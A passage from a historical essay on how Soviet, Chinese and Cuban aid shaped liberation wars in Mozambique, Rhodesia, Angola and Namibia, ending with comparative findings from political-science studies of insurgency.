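Mondlane never fully won Moscow's trust. The Soviet Union gave him weapons but no cash, though it gave cash to the leaders of the PAIGC and the Angolan MPLA. When he asked to attend the Soviet party congress in 1966, the International Department told its ambassador to find a polite excuse to refuse.

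Mondlane believed the Soviets had helped him in 1964 in order to keep China out of Mozambique. In her book, Telepneva doubts that this was the main reason, because Beijing became close to FRELIMO only some years later. She gives more weight to the revolution in Zanzibar in January 1964, which made Soviet officials more hopeful about East Africa. Mondlane had also just returned from Beijing disappointed, so Moscow was in no immediate danger of losing him to China, which supports her view.

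### Chinese instructors and Soviet rockets

FRELIMO began its war in September 1964 with about 250 trained men. Two years later Mondlane claimed to have 8,000. Many recruits trained at Nachingwea in southern Tanzania, where Chinese instructors taught alongside FRELIMO's own officers. The instructors' emphasis on winning over peasants suited a movement fighting in remote farming country. Samora Machel, who ran the training and became military commander in 1966, first encountered Mao's ideas there, but he always said that his Marxism came from his own experience of colonial rule.

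In July 1969 the head of Soviet military intelligence, Petr Ivashutin, complained that FRELIMO's three top leaders all had a "pseudo-revolutionary" Maoist idea of partisan war. He recommended sending a Soviet adviser to correct it.

By then FRELIMO had nearly broken apart. Northern Mozambicans, who supplied most of the soldiers, resented the southerners and people of mixed race who led it. Some also wanted the white teachers out of the movement's school. Mondlane told the Soviet embassy that his opponents had Chinese support, but he knew this was the charge most likely to win Soviet sympathy. On 3 February 1969 a parcel bomb killed him in Dar es Salaam. The evidence points to a Portuguese plot with African help, but nobody has solved the murder.

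FRELIMO survived mainly because Nyerere refused to deal with any other Mozambican movement. Mondlane's early opponents had to leave Tanzania, and those who founded COREMO in Zambia in 1965 received Chinese money but never became a serious force. In 1968 Nyerere's government put one of Mondlane's chief critics under house arrest. Nyerere's support also explains why China kept helping FRELIMO after breaking with other movements that stayed friendly with Moscow.

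Machel, who won the struggle to succeed Mondlane, was better at using the Sino-Soviet rivalry. He visited both Moscow and Beijing in 1971, and Telepneva writes that Soviet officials noticed his attempts to start a bidding war. In Moscow he complained that FRELIMO had received none of the modern weapons he saw there. Rocket launchers arrived in 1972, along with Soviet instructors who trained his men in Tanzania to use them. He wanted recruits who went to the Soviet Union to learn little besides the rockets and to take fewer political classes.

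His bargaining probably helped, but FRELIMO had also spread the war from the far north into Tete province, which gave Moscow a military reason to send more. In February 1973 the Soviet ambassador in Dar es Salaam reported that Tanzania was disappointed with its Chinese military equipment. Soviet officials came to see advanced weapons as their best way to compete with China. But the missiles were not used in combat until April 1974, the month of the Lisbon coup. Portugal then handed Mozambique to FRELIMO, which had no sizable armed rival.

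### The split in Rhodesia

Black Rhodesians outnumbered whites by about twenty to one but had almost no say in government. In 1962 the government banned their main party, ZAPU, led by Joshua Nkomo. In August 1963 a group of his colleagues formed ZANU. They thought Nkomo spent too much time lobbying abroad and too little confronting the government at home. Nehanda Radio's *Gukurahundi massacres Zanla Zipra antagonism part 2* (2012) also describes personal quarrels, especially between Nkomo and Enos Nkala.

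*Negotiating Independence* describes a meeting in the late 1970s at which Nkomo, who was asking for aid, told a senior Yugoslav official that "external influences" had caused ZANU to break away from ZAPU. This explanation was convenient because it left out his own leadership. ZANU sent its first recruits to China only after the split. ZAPU had begun preparing for war before the split, and according to a pro-ZAPU account on the Zimbabwean news site CITE, its first weapons had already entered the country by then.

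In *The USSR and Southern Africa during the Cold War*, Shubin (2008) likewise insists that ZAPU and ZANU each decided for itself to take up arms. He was a Soviet official who worked with such movements, so he had reason to play down Moscow's influence, but his claim is consistent with the order of events.

Foreign aid did make the split harder to mend. Without weapons, ZANU might have had to return to Nkomo within a few years, but Chinese arms let it fight on its own. ZAPU had little reason to share its Soviet supplies with ZANU, and the Khartoum list then publicly committed Moscow to ZAPU. Zambia and Tanzania gave both parties room to operate, and the Organization of African Unity helped to fund both, so neither could cut off the other's support as FRELIMO had done to its rivals.

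### Two armies

ZAPU's army was ZIPRA, and ZANU's was ZANLA. ZIPRA sent men to the Soviet Union to study subjects from artillery to intelligence. *African Soldiers in the USSR* (Alexander and McGregor, 2017) collects the memories of ZAPU intelligence officers who trained there between 1964 and 1979. In the last years of the war, Soviet and Cuban instructors also trained more than 6,000 ZIPRA soldiers in Angola. ZAPU was building a regular army that could take and hold territory, and kept much of it in Zambia.

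ZANLA's Chinese instructors taught it to depend on villagers for food, shelter and information. Its fighters held night meetings called *pungwes*, with songs, dancing and political speeches. Villagers often had little choice about attending. ZIPRA did not hold such meetings, and according to Nehanda Radio it took pride in its better military training.

Veterans of both armies have tended to exaggerate the contrast between them. ZIPRA's own men had trained in different traditions, and *Freedom fighters were strong on ideology*, in the Sunday News, describes friction between ZIPRA's guerrillas and its regular troops in 1979. Geography also mattered. ZIPRA recruited mostly in the Ndebele-speaking southwest and crossed from Zambia and Botswana. ZANLA worked mainly among the Shona, roughly four-fifths of the population, and from 1972 it entered the northeast through parts of Mozambique where FRELIMO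 was fighting.

Nyerere and other neighbouring presidents tried repeatedly to unite the two armies. In late 1975 they got them to form a joint command, but in 1976 recruits from the two armies fought each other in the Tanzanian camps they shared, and most of the ZIPRA men left. According to Nehanda Radio, such clashes were frequent, both in the camps and inside Rhodesia, and killed many people. The two parties formed an alliance called the Patriotic Front later in 1976, but their armies stayed separate.

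The one military advantage of having two armies was that Rhodesia had to defend more than one border. A single command could have achieved this without the killing in the camps.

### The settlement and the election

Mozambique's independence in 1975 helped ZANU far more than anything China sent. Machel let ZANLA use the whole of Rhodesia's eastern border. FRELIMO, which had fought its own war largely with Soviet weapons, became the main host of ZANU, which Moscow refused to arm. Mozambique suffered heavily for this, because Rhodesian forces raided it repeatedly, as they did Zambia.

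Those raids gave the host states a strong reason to want peace. When Britain called a conference at Lancaster House in London in September 1979, ZANU's leader, Robert Mugabe, was reluctant to accept its terms. Machel told him that he could not count on Mozambique if he went back to war. Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, also wanted Nkomo to settle. The pressure came mostly from the neighbours whose land the guerrillas needed, whereas the Viet Minh's arms suppliers had forced it to compromise at Geneva in 1954. The parties signed on 21 December.

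As a ceasefire approached, ZAPU had moved regular units into its home region, partly because ZANLA was advancing towards the southwestern city of Bulawayo. Nkomo wanted to fight the election as one Patriotic Front, but Mugabe ran separately. In February 1980 ZANU won 63 per cent of the vote and 57 of the 80 seats open to black voters. ZAPU won 20 seats, and Bishop Abel Muzorewa, who had governed in partnership with the whites, won three.

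Both guerrilla parties and Muzorewa's supporters used intimidation, and ZANU probably used the most. But the election result closely followed the areas where each army had fought and the languages people spoke there, so intimidation alone is unlikely to explain it. Moscow had backed a loyal party with too small a following. Mugabe established relations with China on independence day, 18 April 1980, but waited until February 1981 to do the same with the Soviet Union.

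### More aid and less unity

Competition between China and the Soviet Union increased the total aid. China built a railway that Moscow and the West had refused to build, and it armed ZANU when Moscow would not. The competition had a smaller effect in Mozambique, and only later, when Machel could bargain for better weapons. Friedman's view that Chinese pressure pushed Moscow into supporting armed struggle therefore fits FRELIMO's experience in the 1970s better than its experience in 1964.

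Movements also lost aid because of the Sino-Soviet rivalry. China refused to aid FRELIMO in 1964 and stopped aiding the PAIGC in 1967. Some of its money went to groups that did little fighting, and it later helped the FNLA in Angola against a Soviet-armed movement. Nkomo told the Yugoslavs that he too was under outside pressure and that he preferred non-aligned friends. Someone at the meeting indicated that the pressure came from Moscow. Yugoslavia, a communist state outside both camps, took care to give ZIPRA and ZANLA equal amounts of weapons and cash, which shows that a patron could help without choosing between them.

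How much foreign support divided a liberation movement depended heavily on the host states. Tanzania recognized only one Mozambican movement, so Chinese money for that movement's rivals had little effect. Rhodesia's nationalists had hosts and suppliers for two armies, and both armies returned home. In February 1981 men from the two forces fought each other inside the new national army. *Fighting erupts in Zimbabwe Army*, a newspaper report from that month, describes gunfire that hit a passenger train near Bulawayo, killing a soldier and wounding two women. Several hundred people died in the clashes around the city in November 1980 and February 1981.

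In 1983, Mugabe sent the North Korean-trained Fifth Brigade into ZAPU's home region, where it killed thousands of civilians, as many as 20,000 by some estimates. Mugabe's government was responsible, and neither Moscow nor Beijing wanted the killings. But ZANU found it easier to treat ZAPU as an enemy because each party had spent years with its own army and its own supplier. The killings ended after December 1987, when Nkomo agreed to merge his party into Mugabe's.

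## Angola and Namibia, 1974 to 1990

After the Lisbon coup of 1974, Portugal handed Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique to the movements that had done most of the fighting there. In Angola three rival movements, each with foreign backers, claimed power. By the end of 1975 Zaire, South Africa and Cuba had all sent soldiers, while the United States and the Soviet Union funded weapons for opposing sides. The civil war lasted until 2002. The 1988 settlement that removed the foreign armies also brought independence to Namibia, Angola's southern neighbour.

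### Three movements and their backers

The Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA), led by Agostinho Neto, was strongest among the Mbundu people around the capital, Luanda, and among students and educated townspeople. Holden Roberto's National Liberation Front of Angola (FNLA) drew on the Bakongo of the north. It had its bases in Zaire, the former Belgian Congo, which Joseph Mobutu now ruled. Jonas Savimbi's National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA) recruited mainly among the Ovimbundu of the centre and south.

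Moscow had supported the MPLA since the early 1960s but had suspended its aid by early 1974 because Neto had fallen out with Daniel Chipenda, one of his leading commanders. The FNLA looked much stronger. Chinese instructors were training its army in Zaire, and that December a Soviet journalist in Luanda put its strength at 8,000 men. UNITA had about 1,500 trained soldiers. In July 1974 a Paris magazine had published documents showing that UNITA had worked with the Portuguese army against the MPLA.

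Neto recovered with help from Portuguese officers. The new governor, Admiral António Rosa Coutinho, preferred the MPLA, and in November 1974 Portuguese troops helped it take control of Cabinda, an oil-rich enclave. On 1 December Neto told a Soviet ambassador that he had a secret agreement with the Armed Forces Movement, which had carried out the Lisbon coup. According to Telepneva, he claimed that the agreement would keep the FNLA out of power and let the MPLA use Portuguese airfields, roads and vehicles. He was asking for weapons at the time, so he may have exaggerated. But by then Chipenda had gone to Zaire and allied himself with Roberto, which left Moscow with no other MPLA leader to support.

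### The power-sharing agreement and its collapse

On 15 January 1975 Portugal and the three movements signed an agreement at Alvor, in southern Portugal. The movements would share a transitional government with a Portuguese high commissioner and hold elections in October, and Angola would become independent on 11 November. The movements also promised to form a joint army, but the agreement set no limit on the soldiers each could keep outside it and let them maintain separate barracks in Luanda.

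A week later, Washington approved $300,000 for Roberto. On 30 January the Soviet ambassador in neighbouring Congo-Brazzaville told the MPLA that it would receive free weapons, and the first shipment reached Luanda on 18 March. Georgii Kornienko, a senior Soviet diplomat, recalled that the leadership had at first agreed only to political and some material support. A few days later the International Department proposed a limited supply of arms, and the foreign minister reluctantly signed the proposal.

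In late April heavy fighting broke out between the MPLA and the FNLA in the capital. The American consul suspected the MPLA of starting it, while Soviet sources blamed the FNLA. Petr Evsiukov, the Soviet official who had dealt with Cabral in Guinea-Bissau, had come for the May Day parade and spent the night on his hotel floor, away from the windows. His delegation reported that Portugal would not keep the peace and recommended sending the MPLA more arms.

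The three leaders met in Kenya in June and again promised to share power, but full-scale war followed within weeks. By July the MPLA had the upper hand in Luanda. Its weapons still had to pass through Congo-Brazzaville, whose president, Marien Ngouabi, was sheltering some of Neto's critics and wanted Cabinda. Ships carrying arms had trouble docking there until August, when Ngouabi agreed to let through any quantity of Soviet aid.

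### Why Washington and Pretoria stepped in

The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, thought that an MPLA government would be a Soviet gain, and that accepting it so soon after the fall of South Vietnam would make the United States look weak. Many of his colleagues disagreed. Robb (2024), in *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year*, uses American records to show that the defense secretary and the director of the CIA both argued against escalation. They expected Moscow to match whatever Washington sent. Joseph Sisco, one of Kissinger's deputies, thought Angola was "simply not important enough".

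Mobutu also pressed the Americans to act. In June he expelled their ambassador, and he later threatened to accept an MPLA government unless Washington gave him a "concrete demonstration" of its commitment. In July President Gerald Ford authorized a covert CIA operation to send arms to the FNLA and UNITA through Zaire. Telepneva puts the operation's initial budget at $14 million and Robb puts it at $6 million, but both say it had reached about $25 million by August.

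South Africa was more worried about Namibia, which it had taken from Germany in the First World War and still ruled in defiance of the United Nations. The South West African People's Organization (SWAPO) was fighting for Namibia's independence. South Africa expected an MPLA government to give SWAPO bases along the border, whereas Roberto, Chipenda and Savimbi all promised not to.

On 14 October a column of about 1,000 men crossed from Namibia into Angola, with South African officers leading Chipenda's fighters and Angolans who had served Portugal. It took one coastal town after another on its way north towards Luanda.

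Kissinger always denied encouraging the invasion, but the National Security Archive's *Secret Cuban Documents on History of Africa Involvement* (2002) quotes Sisco as admitting that the administration "certainly did not discourage" it. The historian Piero Gleijeses, whose research it presents, also found evidence that the CIA helped South Africa move arms to the front. South Africans later complained that Washington had betrayed them. *Myth and Geopolitics from Below* (2017) treats much of that complaint as myth and argues that people in the region adapted Cold War language to their own purposes. Pretoria's fear of SWAPO gave it enough reason to invade, but American tolerance made the decision easier.

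### Cuban troops and independence

Neto complained about the poor supply of Soviet aid when the Cuban officer Raúl Díaz Argüelles visited him in August. Fidel Castro offered 480 instructors, most of whom had arrived by the end of September. On 2 November about forty of them joined MPLA troops in ambushing the South African column at Catengue, where Cuba suffered its first losses. Two days later Castro decided to send combat troops.

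Roberto attacked Luanda from the north on 10 November, the day before independence, although his South African advisers had warned him that the only road ran through marshes below the hills of Quifangondo. MPLA gunners and about 120 Cuban special forces soldiers shelled his column until it fled. At midnight the last Portuguese officials left, and Neto became president of a state that controlled little beyond the capital. The FNLA and UNITA proclaimed a rival government.

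The table lists the main foreign help in this period. Most of the figures come from Telepneva, and the highest Cuban troop number from Gleijeses.

| Patron | Recipient | Help | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Zaire | FNLA | Instructors, arms and bases | from mid-1974 |
| United States | FNLA | $300,000 | January 1975 |
| Soviet Union | MPLA | Shiploads of arms, and training for over 200 men | from March 1975 |
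| South Africa | FNLA and UNITA | Arms and supplies worth 20 million rand | July 1975 |
| United States | FNLA and UNITA | $31.7 million through the CIA | July to November 1975 |
| Cuba | MPLA | 480 instructors | August and September 1975 |
| East Germany | MPLA | Military aid worth 6 million marks | September 1975 |
| South Africa | FNLA and UNITA | About 1,000 troops by the end of October | October 1975 |
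| Cuba | MPLA | About 1,250 troops in the first weeks, and as many as 36,000 later | from November 1975 |
| Soviet Union | Cuban forces in Angola | Arms worth 35 million roubles | January 1976 |

In late November Cuban and MPLA troops stopped the South Africans south of Luanda by blowing up a bridge and ambushing a second column at Ebo. Meanwhile, South Africa's Angolan partners were losing foreign support because of its involvement. African governments that had wanted a coalition moved towards the MPLA. On 3 December the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping told Ford that South Africa was the "primary problem" and asked him to get it out of Angola. Later that month the US Senate, facing the prospect of an alliance with apartheid South Africa, cut off funds for the covert operation. Pretoria decided on 23 December to withdraw, and its troops had left by the end of March 1976.

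### Who drew in whom

The Ford administration claimed that South Africa had entered Angola to stop the Cubans. Gleijeses argues from Cuban archives that Castro sent troops because South Africa had already invaded. He says Castro did so without telling Moscow and moved the troops without Soviet help for two months. He adds in *Cuba's intervention in Africa during the Cold War* (Oxford University Press, 2016) that the decision wrecked Castro's secret talks with Washington on restoring relations. If so, Castro was not acting out of narrow self-interest.

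*Acting Alone?* (2003), a hostile review of Gleijeses's book in *American Diplomacy*, objected that he had seen only part of the Cuban archives and chosen his sources selectively. The concern is reasonable, because the Cuban government decided what he could see. But Telepneva has since used Soviet records of Castro's conversations with Moscow's ambassador in Havana, and they support Gleijeses's dates. Castro told the ambassador about the troops on 5 November, after the first plane had left. Kornienko remembered that the KGB chief and the defence minister drafted a letter to dissuade Castro, but it was too late to send it.

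According to Telepneva, the historian Odd Arne Westad also credits Castro with much of the initiative, but thinks that Moscow and Havana were in closer contact. Westad says Castro asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, for transport and staff officers as early as August. He also says that Cuban soldiers fought before November and that a Soviet airlift began soon after independence, whereas Gleijeses dates the airlift to January. Telepneva found signs of flights on Soviet long-range aircraft from about 20 December. She agrees with Gleijeses that the only Cubans in Angola before November were instructors, though she puts their number somewhat higher than he did.

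Her larger revision concerns why Moscow armed the MPLA. Soviet leaders saw Angola largely in light of the revolution in Portugal, where the Communist Party had entered the government. They hoped that friendly officers in Lisbon would bring the MPLA to power, and Neto encouraged this hope. He also described the FNLA as a tool of Zaire and the United States. In June 1975 Petr Manchkha of the International Department told a closed meeting that events in Angola were part of an "international imperialist conspiracy". He feared another Congo crisis, in which Moscow's allies had been defeated. At that point Washington had given Roberto only a little money. Its arms programme began the following month, partly in response to Soviet deliveries.

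In late October, Moscow still hoped for a compromise and sent a KGB officer, Oleg Nazhestkin, to tell Neto to make peace with his rivals. New orders reached Nazhestkin in Brazzaville, and on 2 November he told Neto instead that the Soviet Union would recognize the MPLA alone.

Gleijeses is probably right that Castro made his own decision, but Moscow was also involved. In September, at the MPLA's request, it had agreed to send rocket launchers for Cubans to operate, and it flew them to Brazzaville on 2 November. Telepneva finds no military cooperation between the Soviet and Cuban governments before November, but the September agreement comes close to it. Without Soviet weapons, the first Cuban troops would have been far less well armed.

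The order of events also makes it hard to blame any one outsider. China and Zaire were building up the FNLA before Moscow resumed its aid. South Africa approved arms before the Cuban instructors arrived and sent its column afterward. Each government could cite something the other side had just done. The Angolan leaders understood this and used it. In January 1975 Savimbi warned Ngouabi that Zaire was planning to invade, and promised to side with the MPLA if it did.

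### Twelve more years of foreign armies

The MPLA's victory in 1976 did not end the war. UNITA rebuilt its forces with South African help from Namibia, and South African troops repeatedly invaded southern Angola. The United States resumed aid to UNITA in 1986, after Congress lifted its ban. Cuban troops stayed to protect the MPLA government, which gave bases to SWAPO and to guerrillas fighting South Africa and Rhodesia.

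Telepneva puts Soviet arms deliveries to Angola from 1976 to 1988 at 3.4 billion roubles, more than 130 times what Guinea-Bissau's guerrillas had received in their whole war. Shubin puts the total at 3.7 billion up to February 1989. He also cites a Russian military count of 10,985 Soviet advisers and specialists who had served in Angola by 1991.

Soviet and Cuban commanders often disagreed about how to fight the war. In early 1984, during a South African offensive, Castro wanted three Angolan brigades to retreat north to where aircraft could cover them. The chief Soviet adviser, General Konstantin Kurochkin, wanted them to stay where they were. A general sent from Moscow settled the matter by praising "Fidel's wise idea" and turning it into a plan for several lines of defence. That September, Kurochkin argued that UNITA was now fighting a regular war, while the Cuban commander called it a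 guerrilla war. José Eduardo dos Santos, who had become president after Neto's death in 1979, sided with the Cuban commander and called off an offensive. Like Cabral, dos Santos could choose which advisers to follow, but he could not have survived without their governments' support.

In 1987 the Angolan army followed Soviet advice and advanced on UNITA's strongholds in the remote southeast. South African troops stopped it, inflicted heavy losses and besieged the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Castro sent more troops and his best aircraft without consulting Moscow. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was trying to improve relations with Washington and complained to Castro that the decision had been "a real surprise".

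### How Cuban troops became a bargaining asset

The South Africans failed to take Cuito Cuanavale. Castro called this a turning point in African history. South African officers have long denied that they lost there, since they had already broken the Angolan offensive. The Cuban advance that followed probably mattered more. In early 1988 a force that Castro put at 40,000 Cubans and 30,000 Angolans, with SWAPO fighters and some 600 tanks, moved towards the Namibian border in the southwest.

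The United States had insisted since 1981 that South Africa would leave Namibia only if Cuba left Angola. This policy, known as linkage, had let Pretoria delay for years, but it also let Castro use the withdrawal of his troops as leverage. Once his army threatened the border, South Africa had to weigh a settlement against a much larger war. The American mediator, Chester Crocker, asked a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Anatolii Adamishin, to help stop the advance. Adamishin later revealed that Moscow and Havana had already agreed that the Cubans would not cross into Namibia, but kept this secret because the threat was useful as long as South Africa believed it.

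Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed the settlement in New York on 22 December 1988. South Africa accepted elections in Namibia under United Nations supervision, and Cuba agreed to bring home its roughly 50,000 troops by July 1991. In his essay for Oxford University Press, Gleijeses describes the outcome as Pretoria giving in to Castro's demands. He mentions that Washington had demanded a Cuban withdrawal, but not that the settlement required one. Sanctions and the cost of the war had also weakened South Africa's will to stay. But it had held Namibia in defiance of UN resolutions for more than two decades, and it seems unlikely to have left in 1989 without a strong army across the border.

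### SWAPO's part in the settlement

SWAPO had no seat at the talks, although the General Assembly had recognized it in 1976 as the "sole and authentic" representative of the Namibian people. Its hosts and suppliers negotiated on its behalf. Angola and Cuba promised to use their influence to keep SWAPO's fighters well north of the border, though SWAPO itself had not agreed to this.

On 1 April 1989, the day the UN plan took effect, hundreds of SWAPO fighters entered northern Namibia. SWAPO said they had come to report to the UN, while South Africa called their entry a breach of the settlement. The UN had few soldiers in place and let South African units leave their bases. Over the next nine days, those units killed some 300 of the fighters.

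SWAPO nonetheless gained most of what it had fought for. The three governments were carrying out a plan for elections that dated from 1978 and that SWAPO had accepted then. In November 1989 it won 57 per cent of the vote and 41 of the 72 seats in the assembly that would write a constitution, short of the two-thirds it needed to write one alone. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, with SWAPO's leader, Sam Nujoma, as president. South Africa kept the main port, Walvis Bay, until 1994.

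Unlike the Papuans of West New Guinea, Namibians got a free vote. International oversight protected them more than any loyalty from their patrons did. The UN supervised the election while South Africa still controlled the territory, and thousands of foreign observers and soldiers were there to watch.

### The cost to Angola

The civil war in Angola continued. Estimates of the deaths it caused commonly range from 500,000 to 800,000. Most of the dead were civilians, many of whom died of hunger and disease. By 2002 about four million people, roughly a third of the population, had fled their homes within the country, and several hundred thousand more had gone abroad. Land mines remained in the fields and along the roads.

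The Angolan government bought most of its Soviet arms on credit, whereas the guerrillas of Guinea-Bissau had received theirs largely as gifts. Angola owed Russia about $5 billion by 1996, when Moscow agreed to write off roughly 70 per cent. The war also consumed oil revenue that might have been used to rebuild the country. Cuba lost about 2,000 soldiers by its own count.

### Local and foreign causes

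Sobers (2019), in *Independence, Intervention, and Internationalism*, argues that the crisis of 1975 was more than a proxy war. She calls the way it drew in other countries "deliberate and endogenous", meaning that Angolans themselves presented their struggle in terms that would bring outsiders in. The evidence from all three movements supports her. They had competed for years, with different regional followings and leaders who would not serve under one another. Portugal was leaving in a hurry, and whoever held Luanda on 11 November would have the best claim to the state and its oil.

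The strongest evidence that Angola's war had local causes is that it resumed after the foreign armies had left. The last Cubans left in May 1991, and the government and UNITA signed a peace agreement the same month. When Savimbi lost the first round of the presidential election in September 1992, he rejected the result and went back to war. He paid for it largely with diamonds, and the government with oil. Some of the worst fighting of the war came in the next two years, after the Cold War had ended. The war ended only after government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002.

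Both armies went into the fighting with weapons, training and habits that their patrons had given them. In 1974 UNITA was a small guerrilla band, and it would probably have stayed one without South African support. An outside power also had a large effect in Mozambique, where local rivalries were weaker. South Africa helped RENAMO rebels fight the FRELIMO government in a civil war that lasted until 1992.

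Angola would probably have had some kind of war in 1975 even without foreign involvement, but it would likely have been shorter, because the losing side would have run out of ammunition. Instead, whenever one side came close to winning, a foreign patron rescued the other. Cuba did this for the MPLA in 1975, and South Africa did it for UNITA in 1987.

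## What the seven cases show about outside patrons

In most of the seven cases, the side with communist weapons gained all or much of the territory it was fighting for. But more aid did not reliably bring more success. Angola's government received far more Soviet military aid than the guerrillas of Guinea-Bissau, yet its war lasted until 2002.

| Case | Patrons | Main help | Opponent's backers | Route | Result | Cost to the recipient |
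|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | China, Soviet Union | Artillery, shells, training | United States | Chinese border, open from 1950 | French defeat, independence in the north | Partition under pressure from its patrons |
| Algeria | Arab states, China, Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia | Recognition, cash, arms | NATO allies, half-heartedly | Egypt to Tunisia, then blocked by French fences | Independence | An army in exile that took power |
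| Guinea, Ghana, Congo | Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia | Credits, experts, a few aircraft | Belgium and the United States, in the Congo | By sea to Guinea and Ghana, by air to the Congo | Development plans abandoned, Lumumba killed | Unfinished projects, American hostility |
| West New Guinea | Soviet Union | Warships, bombers, crews | NATO allies who would not fight | By sea to Indonesia | Indonesian rule | Large debts for Indonesia, no free vote for the Papuans |
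| Guinea-Bissau | Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Cuba | Rockets, missiles, training | France, West Germany, American caution | Through Guinea | Independence | Loss of Chinese aid, a powerful army |
| Mozambique, Rhodesia | Soviet Union, China | Arms, instructors | Portugal's NATO suppliers, South Africa | Tanzania and Zambia, later Mozambique | Independence, majority rule | In Rhodesia, two hostile armies |
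| Angola, Namibia | Soviet Union, Cuba | Heavy arms, troops | South Africa, United States, Zaire | Congo-Brazzaville, then Luanda | MPLA government, Namibian independence | Debt and 27 years of civil war in Angola |

### Arms and bargaining

Patrons helped in three ways. They helped directly by supplying weapons and training that a movement could not get elsewhere. They gave movements bargaining power when one government's offer led another to offer more. They also helped indirectly when the colonial power or the United States made concessions to keep communists from gaining ground. These concessions could benefit people who had never received Soviet weapons.

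The direct effect of outside weapons is clearest where much the same army fought before and after they arrived. The Viet Minh failed at Na San in 1952 and won at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 with far more artillery. Guinea-Bissau's guerrillas began larger attacks once they had anti-aircraft missiles. Rifles usually mattered less, because guerrillas could capture or buy them. In Algeria, even plentiful weapons had little direct effect because French border fences kept most of them out of the country.

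Bargaining with rival patrons worked best for governments. Ghana had cocoa, a vote at the United Nations and a planned dam that either bloc could finance, and Nkrumah got Western funding for the dam. Samora Machel's appeals to both Moscow and Beijing probably helped FRELIMO get better weapons. But bargaining required a credible offer from a second patron, which the Algerians lacked for much of their war.

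### Fear of communism in London and Washington

On 3 February 1960 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told South Africa's parliament in Cape Town that a "wind of change" was blowing through Africa. He said the great issue of the next forty years was whether the uncommitted peoples of Asia and Africa would "swing to the East or to the West". He hoped that successful self-government within the Commonwealth would keep them out of the communist camp.

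Macmillan was speaking to white, strongly anticommunist politicians, so he had reason to choose this argument whatever his own motives. But British officials made similar arguments in private. In a 1959 review of Africa's next ten years, they warned that Africans might turn to the Soviet Union if Western governments seemed reluctant to grant independence, but that leaving too quickly could open large areas to communist exploitation. In August 1957, the US National Security Council had similarly judged that premature independence would harm American interests as much as old-fashioned colonialism would.

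The same fear could justify leaving sooner or staying longer, so it cannot fully explain why Britain sped up its withdrawal. In January 1959 British planners were still thinking of independence for Tanganyika in about 1970 and for Kenya and Uganda in about 1975. All three were independent by the end of 1963, although no communist government had armed a revolt in any of them.

Between the two dates, Britain saw how much violence and repression staying could involve. In March 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp in Kenya beat eleven prisoners to death. That July an official inquiry described Nyasaland, now Malawi, as temporarily a police state. Iain Macleod, who became colonial secretary in October, later said that any slower policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. The prospect of repeated emergencies probably swayed ministers more than Soviet influence did. But the two were connected,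 because communists were most likely to gain a following during a long colonial war, such as the one France was then fighting in Algeria.

The indirect effect mostly helped nationalists who could show that they were not communists. In September 1948 the Indonesian republic crushed a communist revolt at Madiun. When the Dutch attacked the republic that December, Washington threatened to withhold aid from the Netherlands, which conceded independence a year later. In British Guiana, by contrast, voters elected a left-wing party under Cheddi Jagan in 1953, and Britain suspended the constitution after 133 days because it feared a communist takeover. The colony became independent only in 1966, after Britain had changed the electoral system under American pressure and Jagan had lost office.

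### Independence without a patron

India became independent in 1947 without communist arms. Britain was deep in debt after the war, the Indian National Congress had an enormous following, and a naval mutiny in February 1946 made British commanders doubt whether they could rely on Indian forces. If anything, loyalty to Moscow had held India's communists back. They opposed the Congress's 1942 campaign to make the British leave, because Britain and the Soviet Union were then allies against Germany.

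Riots in 1948 led Britain to begin constitutional reform in the Gold Coast, now Ghana. Nkrumah won the 1951 election while in prison and spent the next six years negotiating independence. The first Soviet ambassador arrived in 1959, two years after independence.

Malaya and Kenya are harder tests, because their rebels fought and lost. Malaya's communist guerrillas began fighting in 1948, largely with weapons left over from the Second World War, some of which Britain had supplied for use against Japan. The British moved about half a million people, mostly rural Chinese, into guarded villages to cut the guerrillas off from food. In Kenya, the Mau Mau rebels fought from the forests from 1952 with few modern guns and no friendly state across the border. British forces had defeated them by the end of 1956, after killing more than 11,000 of them, by the official count.

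Malaya nonetheless became independent in 1957 and Kenya in 1963, but the rebels did not take power in either country. Britain handed power in Malaya to anticommunist politicians, partly because independence deprived the guerrillas of their best argument. In Kenya, power went to Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British had imprisoned on very doubtful evidence as the leader of Mau Mau. He gave the former forest fighters little.

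A colony therefore did not need an outside patron if its ruler was prepared to leave. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, but, as Shubin points out, decolonization then stopped at the Portuguese colonies, Rhodesia, South Africa and Namibia. The governments there would not negotiate majority rule, and armed movements had few sources of weapons besides the communist states. Even in these territories, patrons may have influenced who took over the state more than whether white rule would eventually end. FRELIMO, the MPLA and the PAIGC all took office with armies their patrons had equipped.

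The cases influenced one another, which weakens this comparison. British ministers knew what had happened to France in Vietnam and Algeria. By supplying guns used at Dien Bien Phu, China may have helped persuade Britain to leave colonies that China had never supplied.

### Evidence from larger samples

Political scientists have looked for the same effects in hundreds of wars. Enterline and Magagnoli's *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed* has the sample closest to a set of colonial wars. They used histories to decide whether a foreign power defeated the insurgents in each of 66 cases. The foreign power won in 24 cases before 1946 (72 per cent) but in only 16 afterwards (48 per cent).

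This drop of 24 percentage points coincided with the arrival of communist patrons, but also with the bankruptcy of European empires and the growth of much stronger nationalist movements. The figure also measures military success, which is not the same as keeping the colony. Britain, for example, won militarily in Malaya and Kenya but still left both.

Lyall and Wilson's *Rage against the Machines* (2009) tested the effect of outside support more directly. It compared 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states were more likely to lose when the insurgents had external support. States were also more likely to lose when occupying another country, as all colonial rulers were in some sense.

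*Rage Against the Machines* attributes states' more frequent defeats mainly to the mechanization of armies after the First World War, rather than to either of these. Soldiers who travel in vehicles spend less time among local people, so they learn less about who the insurgents are and punish the wrong people more often. If this is right, states would have begun losing more often even without communist aid. The paper supports the argument about vehicles with a close comparison of two American divisions in Iraq. It has no such comparison for external support, so that finding is only a correlation.

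Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, asked how rebels fought instead of whether they won. They sorted 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004 into three types:

- In irregular wars, a weaker rebel force avoids open battle with the army and fights as guerrillas.
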